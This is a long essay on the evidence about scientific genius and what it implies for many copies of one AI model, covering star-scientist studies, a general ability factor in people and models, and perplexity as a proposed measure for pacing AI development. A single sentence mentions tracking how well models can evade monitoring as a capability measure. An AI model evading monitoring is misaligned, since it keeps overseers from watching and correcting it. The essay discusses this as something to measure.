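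Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, extended the model to other creative work, including film and music, and again found that the biggest hit could come at any point in a career. Stanley Kubrick's came 30 years after he started, while Michael Jackson's came much earlier. However, the personal factor may not be quite constant. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's best works tend to come close together.

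Q may reflect something other than talent. Sinatra and colleagues write that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a scientist's education, university or field, and that they do not know where it comes from. The physicists they studied had also all survived for decades in a competitive profession. A scientist who always chose better projects would have a higher Q, so the model cannot separate research taste, or skill at choosing and learning from research, from skill at carrying out projects.

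Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, makes the stronger objection that the same patterns can appear with no talent at all. Scientists copy many of their references from other papers, often without reading the cited work. Simkin had earlier traced repeated misprints in reference lists and estimated that about 80% of citations are copied. A nonexistent paper, used as a sample reference in a publisher's template, collected 400 citations.

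Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists who each published 25 papers. Other scientists copied citations, favoring authors who were already well cited. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations were distributed purely by chance, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of the curves for pure chance, which made their own model look better by comparison.

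The simulation shows that repeated success, as measured by citations, is weak evidence of talent, but it doesn't show that talent is absent. Simkin found only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, was not on it. But as Simkin acknowledges, 6 of 22 is far more than chance would produce, because fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on the list. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q was better than total citations at identifying Nobel laureates. Citations appear to be loosely related to merit and more closely related to fame.

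### What happens when a star disappears

Researchers can study how much science depends on exceptional individuals by looking at what happens when one dies. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined the effects of 112 eminent academics' early and unexpected deaths on their collaborators. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. This suggests that a star contributes something colleagues can't easily get from anyone else, though they still produce most of what they did before.

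A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at whole areas of research rather than collaborators. Its title refers to a saying associated with the physicist Max Planck, that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The study compared 3,076 small subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been working when they died with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

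After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes combine like this:

(0.11 × −20.7%) + (0.89 × 8.6%) ≈ +5.4%

That is close to the study's direct estimate of a 5.2% rise, which could be due to chance. Quality changed more, with the number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rising by about 38% and the number in the bottom quarter not rising.

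The newcomers were mostly outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central problems but drew on different earlier research and rarely cited the star. The stars don't seem to have used official power to keep them out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on government funding panels and three had edited journals. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous expert. The increase was larger after the deaths of more eminent stars.

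These results show that after a star dies, other people's work in the field more or less keeps up and moves in a new direction. The comparison left out the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so it cannot show how much the field lost when those papers stopped. The results therefore don't establish that science does better without its stars, though they are sometimes read that way. The stars were also the most successful 5% or so of American academic life scientists, a much broader group than the geniuses of popular history.

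In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none, and the economist Fabian Waldinger studied the effects. Waldinger (2010) found that doctoral students in mathematics had worse careers if their department had lost eminent professors. But in a 2012 paper he found that losing distinguished colleagues in their own department did not make the remaining scientists less productive.

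In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists with the Allied bombing of university buildings. In the short run, losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted for decades. Losing stars was especially harmful because they attract other good scientists. Exceptional people are therefore very hard for a department to replace, but the loss to science as a whole was smaller because many of the dismissed scientists kept working in other countries.

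### Medallists who made it and medallists who didn't

Studies of established stars begin after success has brought them money and attention. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) instead begins with the teenage scores of all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Those with higher scores were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, publish widely cited work and receive the profession's highest honours. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments.

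That ratio is good evidence that a few people differ from other able mathematicians before their careers begin. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on whether the difference comes from inborn ability or practice. Both chances in the ratio are also small, since only about one participant in 500 won a Fields Medal. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) extended the work to olympiads in other sciences and found that medallists account for 5% of the winners of major science prizes overall and 13% for prizes in mathematics. Most great scientists were therefore not olympiad medallists, though many had no chance to compete.

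Participants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers and receive 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Some may have chosen better-paid work. Agarwal suggests in the IMF's magazine F&D (2025) that others lacked access to top universities, institutional support and international networks. He adds that roughly nine in ten of the world's young people grow up in developing countries, while most Nobel Prizes in science have gone to people born in the United States, Europe or Japan.

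Talent is unusually valuable, and a good deal of it goes to waste. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gap between countries would have raised the participants' total citations by 17%. If many people who could have made great discoveries never got the chance, genius is less rare than it appears.

### Would someone else have found it?

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such multiple discoveries, which two or more people made independently at about the same time. They argued that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts, which would mean that Newton got to calculus early but wasn't essential to its invention.

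More recently, British and German inventors developed the jet engine almost simultaneously. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* notes that these inventors were either outside the aircraft industry or not specialists in engines. The institute, which favours free markets, uses the story to praise individual inventors over organised research. But the story also shows that the jet engine would have been invented even if one of them had given up.

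A list of multiple discoveries is biased because it can't include a discovery that nobody else was close to making. It also depends on what counts as the same discovery. Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus, for example, used different notation and rested on different ideas. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, has developed a more systematic method. He looks for papers published close together that later scientists repeatedly cite side by side for the same finding. This avoids relying on famous stories, but it still finds only cases where both teams published.

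The sociologist Robert Merton thought that even the solitary discoveries were often unrecognized multiples. Many scientists abandon a project when they learn that someone has beaten them to it, so there is no record of how close they came. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples. They also went through some 400 papers by the physicist Lord Kelvin and found at least 32 discoveries that other people had made too. About thirty other scientists had made them, some as eminent as Kelvin and others much less so.

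Merton concluded from Kelvin's career that other scientists could have made any one of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them to make them all. This reconciles much of the evidence, and it fits the finding that one physicist with a high Q produces about as many highly cited papers as ninety ordinary ones. It leaves open how long the other scientists would have taken, which matters because many more people would have died if a discovery such as penicillin had come fifty years later.

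### Teams and inherited knowledge

Scientists increasingly work in teams. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) analysed 19.9 million papers and found that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams also received more citations than papers by single authors, and this advantage grew over time. By the end of the period, a team's paper in science and engineering was more than six times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Some of this advantage may exist because teams have more people to publicise the work, or because good scientists find it easier to attract collaborators.

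Jones argues that teams have grown because knowledge accumulates while human lifetimes don't get much longer. Each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, so people specialise and need to work together. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter in a textbook on the science of science, reports that individual output stayed quite stable over the past century in a database of 53 million authors, even as teams grew.

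People depended on one another long before modern science. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human achievements come mainly from knowledge that groups accumulate, and only a little from individual cleverness. He imagines two populations, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. In one lifetime, a Genius has a one in 10 chance of working out a certain invention alone, and a Butterfly has a one in 1,000 chance. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, and each Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend knows the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend.

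The share of the population that ends up with the invention, x, settles where this equation balances:

x = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × x)ᶠ]

Here a is the chance of inventing it alone, s is the chance of learning it from a friend who has it, and f is the number of friends. For the Geniuses, with a = 0.1, s = 0.5 and f = 1, x is 18%. For the Butterflies, x is 99.9%, although each of them is a hundred times less likely to invent it alone.

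Henrich made these numbers up, and they concern how widely people know an invention. The Geniuses would still be the first to make it, by a wide margin. The example is useful because it separates having an idea from having a society that keeps it, which the folk picture treats as the same thing. Henrich's best-known real case is Tasmania, whose people seem to have lost several complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, although archaeologists dispute whether isolation was the cause.

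### Ideas are getting harder to find

If great individuals drove progress, a world with many more scientists should have more of them and should advance faster. It hasn't obviously done so. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the number of people working on them:

Growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

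"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" presents computer chips as its clearest case of falling research productivity. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The paper estimates that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

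Research productivity may have fallen because researchers found the easy ideas first, or because newer researchers are less able, since a profession that grows eighteenfold has to recruit beyond the most talented. Bloom and colleagues partly allowed for lower ability by measuring research effort as spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so a lower-paid researcher counted for less. Lower ability may explain some of the decline in chip research productivity, but to explain all of it, the seventeen researchers added for each original one would have to contribute almost nothing. Agarwal and Gaule accordingly argue that growth depends on who becomes a researcher as well as how many do.

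### A million copies of one scientist

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would consist of copies of one model, unlike any human population in history. Shockley noticed that the best researcher in a laboratory may produce ten times as much as the average one for only 50% to 100% more pay, and concluded that employers should hire from the top of the range. A developer can go much further by copying its best model as often as its computers allow. That would end the scarcity of exceptional people, which is a large part of what makes the folk picture persuasive.

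The copies might waste effort by working on the same things. If N copies each choose at random among K equally promising problems, the number of problems that at least one copy works on is about:

K × (1 − e^(−N/K))

If a million copies of an AI each chose one of a million problems at random, about 368,000 problems would have no copy working on them and about 264,000 would have two or more. Identical copies with identical information could do much worse, because they might all choose the same problem. The copies could avoid this duplication fairly easily by keeping a shared list of the problems already taken. Human scientists duplicate one another's work partly because they compete for credit and hide what they are doing, but a developer has no reason to make its copies compete this way.

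Lack of diversity is harder to fix. Suppose the copies have to judge whether a research direction is promising, and their errors are correlated. The average of their opinions is then worth only this many independent ones:

Independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of a million copies of an AI model have a correlation of 0.1, the copies are equivalent to about ten independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to two. Nobody knows what the correlation will be for future systems. Developers could lower it by giving copies different training, instructions or evidence, or by using models from several companies.

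In the subfields that changed direction after a star's death, the new ideas came disproportionately from outsiders who had read different papers. A science run by copies of one model might have no outsiders. But Azoulay and his co-authors think those outsiders had stayed away because a famous expert discouraged them. Copies would have no careers to protect, and developers could assign some of them to challenge the prevailing view.

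The copies would also share weaknesses, which would limit how much they could help one another. In Shockley's model, a scientist who writes badly can find a colleague who writes well, but if one copy writes badly, they all do. If a system were twice as good as a human researcher at seven of the eight hurdles and a hundredth as good at the other, its output per attempt would be 2⁷ ÷ 100, or about 1.3 times the human's, and adding copies would not raise it. Human partners could help with the weak step, but there would be far fewer of them than copies.

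The copies' great advantage is that they can share what they learn. In Henrich's equation, the Geniuses do badly because they succeed in learning from a friend only half the time. If they always succeeded (s = 1), the share of Geniuses with the invention (x) would rise from 18% to 100%, even if each had only one friend. Human experts take years to train a successor, and some of what they know is lost when they die, which may be why the collaborators of star scientists who died never fully recovered. A developer can put one copy's discovery into a shared library or train it into the next version of the model. The copies would still need to find the right item in the library and recognise its importance, so the sharing would be very good but not perfect.

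Running many copies of an AI would also give it more chances to get lucky. In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, a million copies that each wrote 100 papers would produce a million times as many highly cited papers as one copy. However, their single best paper would have only about twenty times as many citations as one copy's best paper, because each further increase in citations takes many more attempts. Even this estimate is generous, since the model assumes that scientists never run out of good projects.

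Bloom and colleagues give reason to think that ideas get harder to find. At the historical rate of decline in research productivity, a thousandfold increase in research effort would offset ten halvings, or about 130 years of decline. But a thousand times as many researchers would also use up the easier ideas much faster, so the boost to growth would fade well before 130 years had passed.

If multiple discovery is as common as Merton believed, people would eventually have found much of what the copies found at first. The copies would still find it sooner, which would matter a great deal to someone with a disease that human researchers would not have learned to cure until 2060.

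## Does brilliance in one field carry over to others?

Amodei's "country of geniuses" would need a model that is outstanding at biology, negotiation and statecraft as well as mathematics. So far, AI's most impressive results are in mathematics. How much we can infer from them about the other fields depends on how strongly these abilities are correlated, in people and in machines.

### How psychologists find g

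In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the marks and test results of a few dozen boys at a preparatory school. Boys who did well in classics tended to do well in French, English, mathematics and music too, and no two subjects had a negative correlation. Spearman proposed that every subject draws on one common factor, g, to a greater or lesser degree. That degree is the subject's loading. If two subjects have nothing in common except g, then:

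Correlation between two subjects = loading of the first × loading of the second

In Spearman's table, classics correlated 0.78 with English and 0.70 with mathematics, and English correlated 0.64 with mathematics. The only loadings that fit these correlations are about 0.92 for classics, 0.84 for English and 0.76 for mathematics. Fitting three subjects proves little, so a fourth is needed as a check. Music correlated 0.63 with classics, which gives it a loading of 0.68. It should then correlate 0.58 with English and 0.52 with mathematics, and the actual correlation was 0.51 for both.

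Modern researchers use many more tests and need extra factors for verbal, spatial and other abilities, but they still find g. The psychologist John Carroll found it when he reanalysed more than 460 sets of data for a 1993 book. It usually accounts for a little under half of the differences between people on a varied set of tests.

Godfrey Thomson, a rival of Spearman's, pointed out in 1916 that a common factor need not come from a single power in the brain, because tests that draw on overlapping skills would also produce one. Suppose there are a thousand small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 skills and correlate at about 0.5, even though there is no general ability. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right.

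### How far a gift carries

Whatever causes it, g helps predict performance at school and at work. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of about 0.8 between g at age 11 and exam results at 16. Ability tests predict job performance less well. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that correlation at about 0.31, well below the 0.51 that psychologists had long accepted.

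With correlations of this size, many people can still be brilliant at only one thing. Suppose ability in two fields correlates at 0.5, and someone is one in 740 in the first. On average, such a person will be only about one in 15 in the second, with about a 4% chance of being one in 740 there too. That is about thirty times the usual chance, so Galton was right that eminent people tend to be widely gifted, but most people this exceptional in the first field would not be as exceptional in the second.

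Even this may overstate how far brilliance carries over, because abilities seem to correlate less strongly in very able people, a pattern psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. In 1927, Spearman found an average correlation between tests of 0.47 among ordinary children and 0.78 among children with learning difficulties. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel (1989) found correlations about twice as high in the lowest-scoring groups as in the highest. A test that is too easy for able people can produce the same pattern artificially, so some researchers doubt the law, but a meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling (2017) supported it. One possible explanation for the pattern is that a serious weakness in something basic, such as attention, lowers every score, while people without such a weakness differ in more specific ways.

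Practice carries over even less than talent does. A student known as S.F. spent more than 200 hours learning to repeat strings of digits for the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues, and raised his limit from seven digits to 79. He could still repeat only about six letters, because he had learned to group digits into running times, a method that worked only for digits. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed experiments in which people trained at chess, music or memory exercises, and found that the benefit to very different skills shrank almost to nothing in studies with good control groups.

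Schooling is the main exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that an additional year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. But schooling lasts years and covers many subjects, so it may raise IQ by teaching many skills separately.

The mathematician John von Neumann is the usual example of someone whose brilliance carried over to other fields. He did important work in set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory, computer design and the physics of the atomic bomb. Turning a problem into mathematics helps in all of these fields, so his career could equally show one gift with many uses. In politics, he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which few people now think would have been wise. Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, but they did no better than a placebo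 in trials at the Mayo Clinic. Kary Mullis, another chemistry laureate, denied that HIV causes AIDS.

These stories illustrate the statistics but add little evidence. People remember a laureate's strange opinion because it is surprising, and nobody counts the laureates who were sensible about medicine. Pauling and Mullis may also have erred because fame shielded them from criticism.

### The common factor in AI models

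David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) applied Spearman's method to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though each increase in size brought a smaller gain. They left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement (what a model has absorbed from its training).

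The research group Epoch AI goes further and gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates how able the candidates are and how hard the questions are at the same time:

Expected score on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s is 2, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 88%. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the benchmarks, so developers can compare models that were never tested on the same ones. On Epoch AI's original scale, the best models improved by about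 0.6 units a year, the same as the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The method gives each model a single score, even if one score is not enough to describe its abilities. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for differences between models that this score misses, and found a second, smaller pattern that he named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were better at agentic tasks than expected from their overall scores, and worse at vision and mathematics.

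A common factor among models also means something different from a common factor among people. Psychologists usually compare people of the same age. If they tested everyone from four to eighteen together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. AI models vary enormously in size, training computation and release date, and these differences can make scores on different tests correlate in the same way. Many of the 591 models were also adapted from a few originals, so the sample contains far fewer than 591 independent cases.

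A correlation between skills across models does not show that improving one skill in a model will improve another. A developer with more money can buy better training in both chemistry and law, so the scores will rise together even if training in chemistry does nothing for law.

### The argument from the Moon

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for general intelligence starts from human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at making hand axes, hunting and outwitting one another. It did not favour understanding rocketry, yet people with brains of almost the same design went to the Moon. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but people can look at both and learn to build either. Yudkowsky concludes that optimising a mind for a narrow range of tasks can produce abilities that extend far beyond those tasks. If so, an AI trained mainly on text, code and mathematics may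 become capable well beyond those fields.

The Moon landing shows that human brains can learn trades that no ancestor practised. No hunter ever reached the Moon, and Apollo took about 400,000 people and several centuries of accumulated physics, which fits Henrich's view that groups matter more than individual cleverness. But the project also needed people who could learn the work, which no chimpanzee could have done. The landing doesn't show that someone who has mastered one trade is any good at the next before learning it, and S.F.'s letters suggest otherwise.

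Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the brain and AI safety, suggests a mechanism for such carryover in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, and that people use it to learn language, chess and quantum mechanics. People blind from birth use the "visual" part of the cortex when they read Braille, which is often cited as evidence for this. Humans could not have evolved a special circuit for quantum mechanics, so they must learn it with a general method.

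Byrnes does not think that today's language models work this way. He expects someone to discover a fairly simple algorithm closer to the brain's, and AI to become far more capable soon afterwards. On his view, the uneven abilities of current models are little evidence about their successor, which makes his forecast hard to test in advance. And since everyone's cortex would run the same algorithm, something else must explain the differences between people, including the narrowness of many brilliant ones.

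### The argument against a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence runs along a single line from village idiot to Einstein. If intelligence were one quantity, he argues, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by it, but nobody can. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is poor at much else. Kelly thinks human intelligence is also specialised, suited to our survival on this planet. He adds an argument from engineering that nothing can be the best at everything, because improving a design in one respect makes it worse in another. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

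Superintelligence does not require a single scale of intelligence, because one mind can differ from another in a hundred abilities and be better in all of them. Kelly's argument that abilities trade off against each other is more relevant, but such trade-offs apply when resources are fixed. A developer with ten times as much computing power can improve a model at both chemistry and French.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he writes that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data, so a high score may reflect only the amount of data used. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Chollet also doubts that human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. People are very good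 at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. Although the two problems are mathematically similar, human vision helps only with the first.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the case most carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so a ranking can depend on the weights chosen. Suppose an AI scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, and a person scores 60 and 80. The person is ahead by 70 to 65 if both subjects count equally, but the AI is ahead by 73 to 67 if mathematics counts double.

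Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish "familiar intelligence", which follows the usual human pattern of abilities, from the "strange intelligence" of AI, which combines superhuman skill with surprising errors. An odd failure is therefore weak evidence that a system is unintelligent. People are intelligent yet fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a being that doesn't. A high IQ score is likewise weak evidence of a machine's other abilities, even though it goes with other abilities in people.

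This criticism weakens some forecasts more than others. Bostrom's equation for the speed of takeoff gives a rate of change in intelligence, so it requires intelligence to be a quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that intelligence cannot grow exponentially if minds cannot be ranked in a single order. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence still works, because it only requires a machine to outperform humans in nearly every field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider that outcome much less likely than a machine with great strengths and some lasting weaknesses, because they expect AI to continue to be built differently from humans.

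### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on uneven ability. Its questions are ones that people find easy and that at least one AI model had got wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. On average, the same five models got all four questions in a group right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row, for 86% of the groups.

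About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. With less reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon's score under the sixteen-answer rule fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 70% to 67% on vision.

People found nearly the opposite tasks difficult from the models. They were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematical tasks, and across 19 types of question, the accuracy of people and models had a correlation of −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest type for people, but models almost always solved it. This is much like the strange intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, although the exam exaggerates the contrast because it included only questions that a model had failed to answer correctly.

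The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. On the questions that opened each group, individual people were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' score on the whole exam. People weren't asked to get sixteen answers right in a row, and at 91% per answer, with independent errors, a person would do so only about a fifth of the time. The true figure would be higher, because people's errors probably cluster on certain questions, as the models' do.

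The published scores also contain a strong common factor. Across the 18 models, scores for mathematical tasks and for vision, both under the sixteen-answer rule, correlate at about 0.87. All 18 models still did worse on vision. A correlation ignores average levels, so it would stay the same if every model lost another 20 points on vision. People who find a general factor in AI and people who call AI uneven can therefore both be right, because better models tend to be better at everything but still have a different pattern of strengths from ours.

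OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on vision, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%, close to its 98% on mathematical tasks. This improvement is evidence against the expectation that AI weaknesses will last, at least those that developers can measure and train away.

### From mathematics to everything else

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of its progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in the autumn of 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

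Patel thinks that skill in mathematics resembles skill in AI research, and that better AI research will then produce models that are better at everything. This argument differs from the old belief in a general gift, though the two sound alike. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that AI has shown little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, not just a list of proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that makes its models measurably better, and persistent searching through known ideas can find one.

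Patel admits that current models are narrow. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But it is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, and he expects automated researchers to make that much progress in a single year. He argues that methods of learning carry over to other fields even when skills do not. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also worked for writing and drawing. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other kinds of work.

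In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks that AI models get good at what they can practise rather than accumulating a single general ability, or g. He cites a company that builds training exercises for models, where an engineer may spend a week fixing one observed failure. The internet holds vast amounts of actual code, but for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. A model that can write well about a board game may still lose at it, and Reed sees no reason why predicting the text of a politician's biography should teach a model to win elections.

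Automated researchers could try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that they could tell whether the simulation was any good. Some of the information does not exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will prefer until they choose, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but he concludes that companies will have to use AI across the economy before it can become superintelligent in most fields.

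Reed and Patel both accept that better data has driven much of the recent progress, but they draw opposite conclusions. Reed concludes that progress will stop where the data runs out. Patel found that public training data improved between 2019 and 2026 mainly through better filtering and the use of artificial data. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in any other field, and he thinks an AI could too.

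Patel is probably right about fields where a computer can easily check the answer, and the quick improvement in vision fits his view. Reed's argument is strongest for negotiation, management and politics, where results may take years to appear and nobody can rerun the attempt.

A good test would use a task that no model has practised. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Yet Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, in 2027. Reed's view will look better if AI does this after long training on each game, while Patel's will look better if it learns new games as quickly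 as people do.

### Is prediction the single scale?

The strongest claim for a single scale now comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of text. If so, the quality of its predictions should be a good measure of the model. The measure is perplexity, or more exactly its logarithm:

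Log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

A token is a word or part of a word, and lower scores are better. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that produced the mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7 and wants companies to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor such models better.

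*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki calling perplexity a possible "shared benchmark for general intelligence". Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total surprise of 100 over the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average surprise per token is 1.0 and 0.77. The second model gets the better score, although it predicts the passage no better.

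*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a limit but shows how a company could cheat it. A model that never produced the letter Z would give every word with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan points out that perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan compared the perplexity of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

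| Model | Log-perplexity before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at prediction, but o3 scored 22 points higher in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four models but ranked third in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so anyone judging by perplexity alone would have thought AI hardly improved in that time.

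These figures support Reed over Pachocki on one point, since practice at tasks added a great deal that prediction had not supplied. But prediction and practice both have large effects, at least in open models, whose weights are public. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open reasoning models. Perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in their capability scores. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best open models.

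Kaplan's table shows that perplexity is the wrong measure, but it cannot show that a single measure is too few, because he tests perplexity against only one other number. He does recommend tracking several measures, including how much AI is speeding up AI research and how well models can evade monitoring. Forecasters most need to know what a model will be able to do, and neither perplexity nor the other number shows this. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki expects new abilities at around 0.7 but writes that he does not know what they will be.

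## Does great discovery come from a sudden leap, and can AI make one?

Developers can train a model on tasks whose answers they can check, but they can't write practice questions about a discovery that nobody has made. Several AI researchers think that such discoveries begin with a leap of insight, as in the folk picture of genius, and that today's AI cannot make that leap. Their usual example is Albert Einstein's theory of relativity, so their argument depends partly on how he and other physicists found it.

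### How physicists found relativity

Einstein published relativity in two stages. Special relativity (1905) compares observers who move at constant speed. General relativity (1915) extends the theory to acceleration and gravity.

Special relativity grew out of a problem with light. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether, so its measured speed should have varied as the Earth moved through the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this variation in 1887 and found none. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink slightly as they move through the ether, which would hide the effect. By 1904 he had equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's, including this one for time:

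t′ = (t − vx/c²) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

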